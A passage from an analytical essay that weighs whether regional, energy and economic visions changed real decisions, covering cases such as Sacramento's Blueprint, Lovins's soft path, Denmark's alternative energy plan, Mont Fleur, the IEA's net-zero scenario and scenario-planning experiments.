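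The reply fits SACOG's stated aims. In its 2010 report, SACOG described the Blueprint's core goal as giving local governments good data and models, and warned against applying the map literally to individual parcels. Eisberg had already written in 2007 that SACOG did not intend to produce a comprehensive regional plan, so this was not a later excuse for disappointing results.

Sacramento does fairly well on this test. The council based its 2008 transport plan on the Blueprint, the state borrowed from it, and Roseville adopted policies in 2005 that followed its principles. Allred concluded that it had put "a regional awareness" into the agendas of local planners, politicians and developers. Even Elk Grove, which did not take part at first, is now planning walkable districts along a public transport route, although such districts have become fashionable in many places, so the Blueprint may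 not be the reason.

People can use a plan without it changing their decisions. SACOG builds its current land-use forecast from plans that cities and counties have already adopted, so agreement between the regional vision and local plans may mean only that the vision was based on them. California's strategies are a clearer case. People use them constantly because planners have to write them, the state has to review them, and some transport projects have to be in them to qualify for money. Driving still rose, and the reform's author thought the process had become paperwork.

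Atlanta does badly on either test, because Vision 2020 left no plan for anyone to consult. Its defenders could say that its main benefit was the contacts it created. Thomson argues something similar for England, that a vision is valuable for what partners learn while making it together. This may be true, but the evidence is thin. Thomson cites Shipley and Michela's experiment, but it gave students a finished vision and so could not test the claim. If better conversation counts as success, visions should be compared with less expensive ways of bringing people together.

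The performance test is fair if someone names the decisions in advance and asks whether they would have gone differently without the vision. Sacramento's transport spending would be a good case to test, because SACOG adopted a regional transport plan in 2002, before the Blueprint, and another based on the Blueprint in 2008. A researcher could compare the projects in each. But some of the change came before the Blueprint, since the 2002 plan had already tried to balance spending on roads with public transport, cycling and walking. That plan's forecast that congestion would still rise by nearly 60% was one reason SACOG started the Blueprint.

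## Energy plans that described a different future

Energy planners usually describe a whole country and give figures for its oil, coal and wind power in a named year. Their visions are easier to check than a map of Sacramento, because statisticians eventually publish the real figures and other forecasters have usually published rival ones for the same year. But checking the figures doesn't show whether a plan influenced anybody, since accurate plans can be ignored and governments can act on plans that turn out badly wrong. The most famous energy vision of the 1970s, by Amory Lovins, was partly an example of each.

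### Lovins's two paths

Lovins's *Energy Strategy* (1976) appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, which many American officials and diplomats read. Lovins was then a 28-year-old physicist representing the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain. He contrasted two futures for the United States over the next fifty years. On the "hard path", the country would continue federal policy, mining far more coal and running 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. On the "soft path", Americans would use energy much more efficiently and move quickly to renewable sources, burning fossil fuels sparingly until renewables met virtually all their energy needs in 2025.

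Lovins started from what people want energy for. By his figures, 58% of the energy that reached American users went to heat, and only about 8% went to uses that needed electricity, such as lighting and motors. He compared heating a house with electricity to cutting butter with a chainsaw. A power station turns three units of fuel into one of electricity and two of waste heat, so a family that heats its house electrically burns far more fuel than the job requires.

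Lovins's soft path was a normative scenario, not a forecast. He was already backcasting: the soft path, he wrote, "works backward from a strategic goal". He called the proportions in his charts "only indicative and illustrative", and he assumed that the government would give renewables "aggressive support".

### The sketch and the year 2000

Lovins sketched American primary energy demand in 2000 at about 95 quads. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, roughly the energy in 170 million barrels of oil. Primary energy is the energy in fuels before power stations waste any of it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the actual total as 98.8 quads in its *Annual Energy Review 2011*, so the sketch was about 4% too low.

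Most official projections made in 1976 put energy use at 130 to 170 quads, which turned out to be 32% to 72% too high. In 1972, the Interior Department assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year. Its projection was almost twice the actual figure, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy forecasting*.

The supply side is harder to check because the usual source contains errors. That source, *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), reviewed long-term forecasts for 2000 and printed the soft path's supply mix next to the real one. Neither list adds up to 100%, so the last two columns of the table use EIA's data instead.

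| Source of energy in 2000 | Soft path, as Craig and colleagues print it | Actual, as they print it | Actual, quads (EIA) | Actual share (EIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 26% | 63% | 62.1 | 63% |
| Coal | 23% | 22% | 22.6 | 23% |
| Nuclear | 0% | 22% | 7.9 | 8% |
| Renewables | 26% | 7% | 6.1 | 6% |
| Total | 75% | 114% | 98.8 | 100% |

The real nuclear share was 8%, and the printed 22% may be the coal figure repeated by mistake. The soft path's 26% for oil and gas could be a similar error. If its shares for coal and renewables are right, oil and gas must have made up the other 51%. Nobody can settle this from the article's text, because Lovins drew the mix as a chart without percentages.

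Other readers of the chart found similar shares for renewables. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, read 30% in 2000, and Energy Tribune (2007) read more than a third by about 2005. Lovins's text implies a rough minimum, because he wrote that in the 1990s the useful output of renewables would begin to overtake the nuclear output in even the most optimistic federal estimates. Eight hundred 1,000-megawatt reactors running two-thirds of the time would produce about 16 quads of electricity a year, or 17% of 95 quads. A renewable share of 26% to 30%, or 25 to 29 quads in 2000, is consistent with that minimum.

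Americans got 6.1 quads from renewables, but that total overstates how close Lovins's sketch came because it includes 2.8 quads of hydropower, which he had left out of his charts as minor and fairly constant. Biomass, such as wood and waste, supplied another 3.0 quads, of which 1.7 were already in use in 1976. Solar and wind together supplied 0.12 quads, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2007*. Excluding hydropower, renewables provided about 3.5 quads, between an eighth and a seventh of the amount Lovins had sketched.

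RenewEconomy's *Did renewable forecasts really fail* notes a common complaint that primary energy makes renewables look small, because it includes the heat that power stations waste. This complaint doesn't defend the sketch, because EIA's figures already credit dams and wind farms with the fuel that a fossil-fuelled plant would have burned to make the same electricity.

The supply side of the hard path fared about as badly. The United States had 104 working reactors in 2000, not 450 to 800.

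### How much the demand figure proves

The demand figure earned Lovins a reputation for foresight, but it is weak evidence that he changed anything. Americans were already becoming more efficient when he wrote. The oil embargo came in 1973, and Congress passed efficiency standards for cars in 1975, the year Lovins began the article. He himself noted that new 1976 cars went 27% further on a gallon than 1974 models.

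The second oil shock, in 1979, and the recessions that followed probably did more than the *Foreign Affairs* article to hold down American energy use. Use fell from 80.9 quads in 1979 to 73.0 in 1983, and did not pass its 1979 level again until 1988.

Forecasters could also get the number nearly right without a vision. Lovins cited work by the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, led by Alvin Weinberg, a leading US advocate of nuclear power. In June 1976, the institute forecast demand of 101 to 126 quads in 2000, with the lower end more likely. The lower figure was about 2% too high, closer than Lovins's 95. The institute had mainly accounted for slower population and economic growth, which earlier forecasters had neglected.

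A match in a single year can also be luck. Craig and colleagues describe a 1963 study, *Resources in America's Future*, that predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly because two errors cancelled out. Its researchers expected too little growth in the 1960s and did not foresee the embargo that slowed growth in the 1970s. Their medium projection for 2000 was more than a third too high. The soft path's match may have been partly luck too. Lovins's sketch showed demand levelling off and then declining after 2000, but actual demand in 2015 was 97.5 quads, about 18.5 above the sketch.

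### Grades for quality and influence

We don't have to rely on the accuracy of the sketch to judge its influence, because somebody asked. Martin Greenberger and colleagues surveyed nearly 200 members of what they called the energy elite about the major energy studies of the 1970s. They used a questionnaire on attitudes to divide the experts into two camps. "Traditionalists" favoured growth, nuclear power and free markets, while "reformists" cared more about conservation and the environment and preferred renewables. Each expert graded the studies from A to E for analytical quality, for media attention and for influence. Craig and colleagues reprint the average grades for twelve studies, including these eight:

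| Study | Quality: traditionalists / reformists | Influence: traditionalists / reformists |
|---|---|---|
| Lovins's soft path | E / A− | A / A− |
| Ford Energy Policy Project | D / A− | A / A− |
| Stobaugh and Yergin | D / A | A / A |
| Ford-MITRE | B / B | A / A− |
| CIA assessment of world energy | C / B | B / A |
| Project Independence Report | C / E | C / D |
| RFF-Mellon | A / B− | D / E |
| Ford-RFF | A / A | D / C |

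Lovins's opponents thought his analysis was the worst of the twelve but its influence among the greatest. Their view of his influence is more convincing than praise from his supporters, since they had no obvious reason to flatter him.

We converted the letter grades for all twelve studies to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an E, and subtracted 0.3 for a minus. The two camps agreed closely about which studies had been influential (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) but not about which were good (0.04). When we average the two camps' grades, quality and influence are only weakly correlated (0.17).

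That low average combines two opposite patterns. Reformists tended to rate the studies they thought better as more influential (0.7), while traditionalists tended to rate the ones they preferred as less influential (−0.5). So the studies that influenced the debate in the 1970s were mostly ones that reformists liked. With only twelve studies, the exact numbers are not reliable.

The survey doesn't show why a study was influential. Studies that got more media attention were usually more influential, but the Ford-MITRE study got a C and a D for attention and an A and an A− for influence. Craig and colleagues explain that some of its participants took important jobs in President Carter's administration and put its main recommendations into effect. The CIA assessment, which warned of trouble with oil supplies, was about as influential as Lovins's hopeful study. It did well because it suited Carter's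 energy plan. The White House had most of it declassified and released, which surprised the analysts who wrote it.

The survey might also have missed slow effects. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, revisited the two studies at the bottom of the table, both published in 1979. Both recommended policies instead of describing a desired future. Among other things, the Ford-RFF study recommended deregulating oil and gas prices and controlling air pollution with tradable permits. Joskow found that American policy adopted many of the study's recommendations over the next 25 years. The study may not have caused this, since many economists were recommending the same things. Still, the vision that everyone remembers may not be the document whose recommendations became law.

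Influence here means the effect on energy debates and policy that experts remembered a few years later, and they were not asked whether Americans had built anything different.

### A president's target

Unlike Lovins, President Nixon had a great deal of official power. Within a month of the first oil embargo, he announced Project Independence, a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues reprint the plan's chart, which they say had little or no analytical basis. One of them, who worked in Washington at the time, remembers it as a sketch to support a policy goal. Some energy experts predicted almost immediately that the plan would fail, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

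The soft path was a sketch too, but Lovins named the technologies and based it on many engineering and economic calculations. He also allowed fifty years, while Nixon allowed about seven, less time than utilities usually needed to plan and build a nuclear power station. Federal officials later supplied some analysis in the Project Independence Report. Both camps in Greenberger's survey graded the report lower for influence than Lovins, so a president's backing was not enough to make a vision influential.

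The United States did become a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, forty years late. By then, drillers had learned to get large amounts of oil and gas out of shale, and hardly anyone would credit Nixon's chart for the change. The same caution applies when supporters of the soft path point to the recent growth of solar and wind power.

### Lovins and his critics

Forty years later, Lovins reviewed his record in the *Solutions Journal Summer 2016* of RMI (originally the Rocky Mountain Institute), the research organisation he co-founded in 1982. He concedes that his foresight about demand "wasn't matched on the supply side" and mostly blames federal policy, which he says was hostile to renewables for 32 of the 40 years. From 1978 to 1987, the government restricted the use of natural gas in power stations, which pushed utilities towards coal. After oil prices crashed in the mid-1980s, Congress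 stopped raising efficiency standards for cars, and new vehicles' efficiency stagnated for two decades. Renewables took off as he had hoped, "but roughly 35 years late", in about 2010.

This is a reasonable defence of the soft path as an account of what was possible, since Lovins had said that renewables would need aggressive support and they didn't get it. But it counts against the idea that the vision steered American energy. If federal policy was hostile for 32 years out of 40, Lovins had failed to persuade the people who made it. The defence is also a little lopsided. He credits his foresight for the match on demand and blames others for the miss on supply, though low demand also depended on a "prompt and serious commitment" to efficiency, which by his own account the government made only in part.

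Lovins has some evidence that he influenced policy. Carter invited him to the Oval Office in 1977 to discuss the article, and later said that it had been very helpful in forming his energy policy. Lovins dates the meeting to about a year after the article, which would put it after Carter announced his first energy plan in April 1977, so the article probably mattered more than the conversation. In 1978, Carter signed PURPA, a law that made utilities buy power from small independent producers. Lovins says that it enabled a "false dawn" of renewables in the early 1980s.

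The energy scholar Vaclav Smil is much harsher. By his estimate, new renewables contributed a tenth of what Lovins had anticipated for 2000. Smil argues that countries need decades to replace one energy source with another because they must also replace power stations, vehicles and pipelines. RenewEconomy replies that Lovins was describing what the country could and should do, not what it would do. That is correct and answers the charge of bad forecasting, but it doesn't answer the charge that his vision had little effect on what Americans built.

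The critics' own forecasts weren't much better. In 2006, Smil pointed to the rising cost of solar panels and denied that new energy technologies would get cheaper exponentially, shortly before panel prices fell sharply. Energy Tribune mocked Lovins for having said in 1984 that American electricity demand would ratchet downward, and with good reason, since generation had risen by two-thirds by 2005. But the magazine then suggested that electricity use would double in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, and use barely grew over the following decade. Energy Tribune also quoted Paul Joskow's rule of thumb for reading Lovins, which was to double his cost estimates and halve his estimates of energy savings, and this is probably a fair adjustment for visionaries in general.

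The fifty years covered by the original sketch have now passed. Renewables supply roughly a tenth of American primary energy, and RMI marked the anniversary in 2026 with an essay called *The Road Not Yet Taken*.

### Denmark's alternative plan

Denmark came much closer than the United States to a single decision between the soft path and the hard one. In 1973, it got about nine-tenths of its energy from oil, nearly all of it imported. Its utilities wanted to build nuclear reactors, and the government included them in its first national energy plan in 1976. That year, a group of university researchers, including the physicists Niels Meyer and Bent Sørensen and the economist Frede Hvelplund, published an alternative plan. They calculated that Denmark could manage without nuclear power by insulating buildings, heating them with waste heat from power stations, and developing renewable sources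 such as wind and sun. Anti-nuclear campaigners could now say what Denmark would do instead.

Danish politicians repeatedly put off the decision on nuclear power. Several of the same researchers published a second alternative plan in 1983, and on 29 March 1985 parliament removed nuclear power from public energy planning. Chernobyl can't explain that decision, because the accident happened a year later. Wind power grew slowly at first and then quickly, from about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990 to 12% in 2000 and over 40% in 2015.

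Two Danish scholars have argued that the plans helped cause this. Henrik Lund, an energy planner at Aalborg University, argues in his theory of "choice awareness" that established companies and ministries tend to present a decision as if there were only one realistic option, partly because they know only the technologies they already run. Outsiders can break this impression by describing a concrete alternative and calculating what it would cost and achieve. Hvelplund makes a related argument about "innovative democracy", in which independent experts and citizens' groups give parliament information that the energy companies would not supply.

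The timing fits their account, since the plan came nine years before the decision. The plan answered a specific proposal and, unlike most inspiring visions, was detailed enough for officials to argue over its figures. But both men are judging work close to their own, as Hvelplund helped write the 1976 plan and Lund has written later alternative plans. Alternative plans also don't reliably change decisions, even in Denmark. Lund describes local cases in which campaigners produced a detailed alternative and lost, including one about a coal-fired power station near Aalborg that opened in 1998.

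In a 2016 article, the Norwegian researchers Per Ove Eikeland and Tor Håkon Inderberg examined whether agency can beat structure in the Danish case. They put more weight on structural conditions, and the lasting interests these create, than on campaigners' efforts.

Much in Danish history supports them. The country had almost no hydropower, no coal mines, and little of the heavy industry that needs large amounts of cheap electricity, so nuclear power had fewer powerful backers. It had strong winds and a tradition of wind power dating to the 1890s. Farmers were used to owning things through cooperatives, and firms that made farm machinery, including Vestas, later the world's largest turbine maker, could make turbines too. In the early 1980s, Danish firms exported thousands of turbines to California, where tax credits and PURPA had created a boom. Later, when Denmark had more wind power than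 it could use, it could sell electricity to Norway and Sweden and buy hydropower back on calm days.

None of this depended on the alternative plan. The government's decision in 1979 to pay 30% of the cost of approved turbines may not have depended on it either, since any government facing high oil prices might have done something similar.

Structure explains the nuclear decision less convincingly. France and Belgium also imported most of their oil, but they responded to the embargo by building reactors. The same problem evidently had more than one solution, much as the two hydrogen firms' interests allowed both investing and not investing. A plan could help a country choose a solution by making it look practical.

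But Denmark might have rejected nuclear power even without the alternative energy plan. Norway had rejected it by 1976, according to Lovins, and Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 not to start a reactor that was already finished. Danes also had a particular reason to be nervous, because Sweden had built the Barsebäck nuclear plant within sight of Copenhagen. The campaign against nuclear power would have existed without the plan, but it would have had a weaker answer when opponents asked what should replace nuclear power.

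The plan probably helped to defeat nuclear power and had a smaller and less certain part in the success of wind. If it did help to defeat nuclear power, that is a real case of steering, because reactors last for decades and would have left much less room for other sources of energy.

The benefit to Denmark's air came slowly. After 1973, Danish utilities switched from oil to coal, which supplied about nine-tenths of the country's electricity in 1990. Without reactors, Denmark initially burned more coal, and only later replaced much of it with wind.

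Smil singles out a projection by Sørensen, who co-wrote the plan, that renewables would supply 49% of American energy by 2005, with wind at 5%. Wind actually supplied 0.04%. Sørensen's projection for the United States, where he had no part in politics, was much further off than his projection for Denmark, where he did. Perhaps he was more persuasive at home, but Denmark was also a much better place to expect wind power.

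### Solar Sweden

Sweden is a closer comparison than America, since it is Denmark's neighbour and had a similar vision at almost the same time. Thomas Johansson and Peter Steen published *Solar Sweden* in 1977 for the government's Secretariat for Futures Studies. It described a country running entirely on renewable energy by 2015, mostly from trees and other plants grown for fuel, along with hydropower, wind and solar. Unlike the Danish plan, it had official sponsors from the beginning.

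By then, however, Sweden was already running reactors and building more. Swedes voted on nuclear power in March 1980, when six reactors were in operation. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out, but the winning one let the country bring its total to twelve reactors first. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last one. In 2010, ten were still running, and parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

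The non-nuclear half of the vision had failed, but the renewable half did better. In 2015, renewables supplied about 54% of Sweden's energy use, against about 31% of Denmark's. Most of it came from hydropower, much of which was older than the study, and from biomass. But the biomass was largely waste from the forest industry, not fuel from the plantations Johansson and Steen had imagined, and solar panels provided almost nothing. A carbon tax introduced in 1991 made fossil fuel expensive for the companies that heat Swedish towns. With its forests, paper mills and district heating, Sweden would probably have burned a lot of wood even without the vision.

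Judged by the share of renewable energy, Sweden came closer to its vision than Denmark did to its own, although Sweden's vision is much less famous. Denmark is known for its wind turbines and its lack of reactors. Which vision "worked" depends on the measure, and it is easy to choose the measure after seeing the results.

### The word Energiewende

In 1980, the Öko-Institut, a research institute that had grown out of the West German anti-nuclear movement, published *Energie-Wende* ("energy turnaround"). Its subtitle promised growth and prosperity without oil and uranium. The scenario was essentially a German version of Lovins's soft path, combining much greater efficiency with renewables and domestic coal, and Florentin Krause, who co-wrote the book, also wrote one with Lovins. The same year, a parliamentary commission on nuclear power compared four energy futures for the country, two of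 them without reactors.

West German utilities kept building reactors for most of the decade anyway. Nuclear power supplied around 30% of reunified Germany's electricity in the 1990s, and the government did not agree with the utilities to phase it out until 2000. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. It reversed itself a few months later, after the Fukushima accident, and "Energiewende" became the usual name for its policy. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, when renewables were producing about half of Germany's electricity, up from about 6% in 2000.

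Many other causes could have contributed in the 43 years between the 1980 book and the last closure. The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents changed German opinion, and Fukushima clearly changed government policy within days. A 1990 law that guaranteed a price for renewable electricity passed parliament partly because Bavarian conservatives wanted to help the owners of small hydroelectric plants. Later, guaranteed prices for solar and wind power attracted millions of investors, most of whom had presumably never read the book.

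The book's ideas still reached government by a route that can be traced. The Green Party, which grew out of the same movement, became a national party in 1980 and joined the federal government in 1998. That government passed the main renewable energy law and negotiated the nuclear phase-out. As with the Ford-MITRE study, people who already believed in an idea took office and acted on it. They might have opposed nuclear power just as firmly without a worked-out scenario. But, as in Denmark, a scenario gave them an answer to the claim that the country would run short of electricity without nuclear power.

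### Why the outcomes differed

All these plans promised a prosperous country that used less energy and got more of it from renewable sources. The largest difference between the countries seems to be what each had already built. The Danish researchers published their plan before any utility had started building a reactor, so parliament could reject nuclear power without closing anything. In Sweden and West Germany, a phase-out meant closing working reactors that were largely paid for and losing the jobs in them. Swedish industry wanted the electricity, and the phase-out failed there. In Germany, it succeeded only after two foreign accidents and the rise of a new party. This fits Lovins's claim that commitment to one path gradually closes off the other, though his American example alone could not establish it.

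If timing matters this much, a vision is most likely to influence what people build when it addresses a decision they have not yet made, but it may still fail. In 1978, *Projet Alter*, by a group of French researchers, described a France running entirely on renewable energy by the middle of the 21st century. It also came early, before most of the French reactors existed. But the French state had committed itself to nuclear power in 1974, a single state-owned company generated most of the electricity, and parliament never held a decisive vote on the programme. By 1990, reactors were producing about three-quarters of French electricity.

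*Projet Alter* is now largely forgotten outside France, while histories of Germany's energy transition often begin with the book that gave the transition its name. A search for alternative energy plans that starts from successful transitions will find the German and Danish plans but miss the French one.

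## Normative scenarios, roadmaps and numerical targets

Most of the energy plans of the 1970s had figures and a date, but few had an owner, someone who controls money or rules and has to answer for the result. Project Independence had a president behind it, but little analysis. A vision with a number, a date and an owner should be easier to act on than a plain description of a better world, and it is easier to check. But officials and companies like to choose targets they expect to reach, so a target that is met may only have been a good forecast.

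### Four stories about South Africa

The Mont Fleur scenarios, one of the most admired attempts to guide a country with scenarios, contained no numbers. In 1991, while the South African government and the African National Congress (ANC) were negotiating the end of apartheid, a German foundation offered the economist Pieter le Roux money for a conference. Le Roux had seen too many conferences where delegates repeated their known positions, so he instead invited 22 people, including politicians, trade unionists, academics and businesspeople, to three workshops at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch. They came as individuals, and Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, led the discussions.

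The group began with 30 stories about the next ten years, including a revolution and a free-market utopia. It dropped the ones that seemed implausible or inconsistent and kept four:

- In Ostrich, the white government avoids a real settlement with its opponents.
- In Lame Duck, a settlement produces a weak government that cannot decide anything.
- In Icarus, a new government spends more than the country can afford, and the economy crashes.
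- In Flight of the Flamingos, the government follows policies it can sustain, and the country grows more prosperous and democratic.

Only the last describes a future the group wanted, and the others are warnings. In his introduction to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), Kahane explains that participants reached it by elimination, after agreeing that revolution, continued minority rule, a constrained majority government and socialism would all fail. They then published the stories in a newspaper supplement, made a 30-minute video and spoke to more than fifty groups. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich."

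Several participants later ran economic policy, including Trevor Manuel as finance minister and Tito Mboweni as governor of the central bank. At his inauguration in 1999, Mboweni assured the country that "we are not Icarus", according to Thought Leader, a South African blog site. Manuel told Kahane that "it's not a straight line" from Mont Fleur to GEAR, the cautious economic strategy of 1996, but that a fair amount of GEAR could be traced back to Mont Fleur. Reos Partners, Kahane's consultancy, goes much further, claiming that Mont Fleur helped to avert an economic disaster. Kahane is more careful in his introduction, where he writes that the ideas were not new and that the project was one of many forums that gave the negotiators a common vocabulary.

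The scenarios' influence is also hard to separate from that of an economic briefing by Derek Keys, a cabinet minister. After participants presented the scenarios to him and some other ministers in 1992, Keys offered to show his own slides on the state of the economy, and the group realised that South Africa was much poorer than they had thought. Manuel discussed the slides with Nelson Mandela, who told a newspaper a week later that the economy might be beyond repair if democracy took too long. The slides were an ordinary briefing about the present, but Manuel remembered them as important because the group was trying to understand the Icarus scenario at the time, so the scenario may have made the briefing more persuasive.

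Critics on the left think the scenarios had a bad effect. Africa Is Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) describes such exercises as a way to get ANC leaders to accept the assumptions of business. Galer's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (2004) quotes the economist Sampie Terreblanche as saying that companies used scenarios to protect their position under democracy.

 

Admirers and critics therefore agree that Mont Fleur changed minds, but both have reasons to exaggerate its influence. The main study of that influence relied mostly on interviews with participants. Galer, a former scenario planner, leaves the question of its influence open. The ANC was also under pressure from foreign investors, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the rand fell sharply a few months before GEAR appeared. Any of these could have pushed a new government towards caution.

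Galer describes two exercises from the same period that were larger than Mont Fleur and allow a rough test of whether numbers help. The mining company Anglo American presented its "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios to between 25,000 and 30,000 people, and growth on the High Road approached 10% a year. The financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual presented theirs to more than 45,000, and Galer thinks their published analysis was the most rigorous of the three. Yet the Nedcor and Old Mutual exercise seems to be less well known among planners than the other two, while Mont Fleur, which put no figures on its scenarios, became famous abroad. Mont Fleur's advantage was probably its participants, much as the Ford-MITRE energy study gained influence when its members joined Carter's administration.

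GEAR, South Africa's 1996 economic plan, did have numerical targets and deadlines, and the finance ministry was responsible for meeting them. The ministry planned to cut the budget deficit to 3% of national income by the end of the decade and to raise economic growth to 6% by 2000. It beat the deficit target, but growth in 2000 was only about 4%, and the hundreds of thousands of new jobs a year that the plan promised did not appear. The ministry could control government spending, but growth and jobs also depended on company investment, which it could not control.

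### A path to net zero

In 2021, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, published the scenario *Net Zero by 2050*. The agency used backcasting, starting from a global energy system with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and working back to more than 400 milestones, such as ending sales of new petrol cars by 2035. Its most controversial finding was that the world would need no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved.

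The scenario is still in use in 2026, but the future it describes has become less attractive. According to Evans (2026), a Carbon Brief article on the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook, warming would now reach 1.7°C and stay above 1.5°C for decades before returning to that level by 2100. The agency expects at least 2.4°C on the world's present course. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* calculates that emissions on the net-zero path would have to fall by 13.4% a year, whereas they fell by only 5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. A vision with a deadline gets harder to achieve every year that people do not follow it, and at some point readers may reasonably conclude that it is no longer possible.

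Politicians have treated the IEA's scenarios as important enough to fight over. *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that in 2020 the agency dropped a scenario based only on existing policies, after campaigners complained, and brought it back in 2025. The article adds that the United States pays 14% of the agency's budget. The agency kept its net-zero scenario despite intense pressure from the Trump administration, according to Beer's *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* (2025).

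The timing of the fall in oil and gas investment doesn't support some Republicans' complaint that the agency's work has discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, which is very critical of the agency, says that companies cut their spending on finding and developing oil and gas by 30% about ten years ago and have not raised it much since. The cut came with the oil price crash of the mid-2010s, years before the agency published its net-zero scenario.

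There is better evidence that the scenario affected diplomacy. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, governments agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable capacity and doubling the rate of efficiency improvements by 2030, goals that the IEA had promoted using its net-zero work. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds the world off track for its renewable and efficiency goals, even though solar panels, batteries and electric cars keep beating expectations. It attributes the fast progress to economics, as these products sell where they are already cheap. According to Evans, the oil and gas shock from the Hormuz crisis also pushed many countries towards electrification in 2026, but that year's climate summit failed to adopt a numerical goal for it.

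The IEA can't make anyone carry out its milestones. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes the net-zero scenario as a pathway to a set goal and states that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) notes that four of the five futures in the latest outlook show only incremental cuts in fossil fuel demand.

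### How carbon removal became a normal option

Climate scenarios may have influenced policy more through one of their assumptions than through the futures they describe. Researchers use computer models to find cheap ways of keeping warming below a limit. From the 2000s, many of these models included a technology called BECCS, in which power stations burn plants that have absorbed carbon dioxide, then capture the gas and bury it. Almost nobody had built such a power station, but 101 of the 116 scenarios likely to stay below 2°C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed in 2014 relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

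Discounting in the models favours this result. Economists usually give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 55 years' time counts as about $14 today. A model that minimises total cost will therefore remove that tonne later rather than spend $15 to avoid it now. Researchers can produce scenarios with a lot of carbon removal this way without being enthusiastic about it.

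Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, argue that pathways relying on carbon removal have a "world-making" power and may create new political realities. On this view, carbon removal on a vast scale appeared in official scenarios so often that it came to seem like an ordinary policy option before anyone had shown that it would work. Other critics fear that the promise of future removal gives governments a reason to postpone expensive emissions cuts. The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in 2016 that governments should plan as if the technologies would not work at scale.

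The order of events supports part of this argument. Modellers used BECCS widely before governments paid much attention to it, and the United States, Sweden and Denmark have since offered large subsidies for carbon removal. But governments had agreed on temperature limits while emissions kept rising, so any honest analyst would have had to consider removing carbon from the air. It is even harder to show that the scenarios delayed emission cuts, because governments had been postponing cuts for years before BECCS entered the models.

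Technology in use has barely changed. In the early 2020s, methods other than planting trees and managing land removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, an amount the world emits in less than twenty minutes. So far, the scenarios have probably influenced research and subsidies much more than the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

### Shell and the experiments on scenario planning

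Kahane brought the scenario method to Mont Fleur from Shell, which had used it for the opposite purpose. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, wrote exploratory scenarios that warned of a possible jump in oil prices. They wanted managers to think in advance about the jump, which the planners did not want and could not have caused or prevented. Galer points out that a company's scenarios usually describe conditions outside its control, while a country's scenarios can include choices the country itself will make.

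Shell, which used scenario planning, coped well with the 1973 oil shock, and by 1981, 38% of large American companies in one survey used the method. But Wack later wrote that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had been acting on the scenarios. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and its rivals differed from it in many other ways. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature on scenario planning as full of apparent success stories that are very weak as science.

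Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgment, all with students. Scenarios made people less confident in one experiment, more confident in another, and less influenced by how a choice was worded in the third.

Their own study was close to an experiment on the people who decide what gets built. They held workshops for American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports. Each expert received one of three or four scenarios of the next thirty years, assigned at random within each type of organisation. The experts voted on which investments would be useful in that future, then heard from the groups with other scenarios.

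Experts who had read one scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it. At the port in the second workshop, 63% of changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. For investments that would be wasteful in it, 69% of changed judgments became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgments. People who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as everyone else.

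This is stronger evidence than a student's stated wish to sign a petition, but it is limited. The experts voted on an investment's usefulness in the scenario shortly before judging it again, so their second judgment may partly reflect a wish to be consistent. They answered on the same day, and nobody measured what the agencies later built. There was also no comparison group that spent a day discussing investments without scenarios.

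Seeing several scenarios, by contrast, hardly changed experts' overall confidence but led them to favour plans that left room for change. In a third workshop, the share of recommendations for building specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) also found that imagining several futures helped players of a business game abandon a strategy that had stopped working, though it helped less when that strategy had previously served them well.

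Exploratory scenarios seem to make people more willing to change course, while a single vivid scenario makes them favour what that future would need. The second effect is more useful for steering investment towards one technology, but it is a concern when it is unclear which technology is best, because experts who read a single scenario shifted their views towards it even though it had been assigned to them at random.

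### The chip industry's shared dates

Chipmakers have done more than anyone else to turn a vision of the future into a timetable. In 1965, Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975, he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. "Moore's law" was an observation about a trend, and companies kept pace with it for more than twenty years without an industry-wide roadmap.

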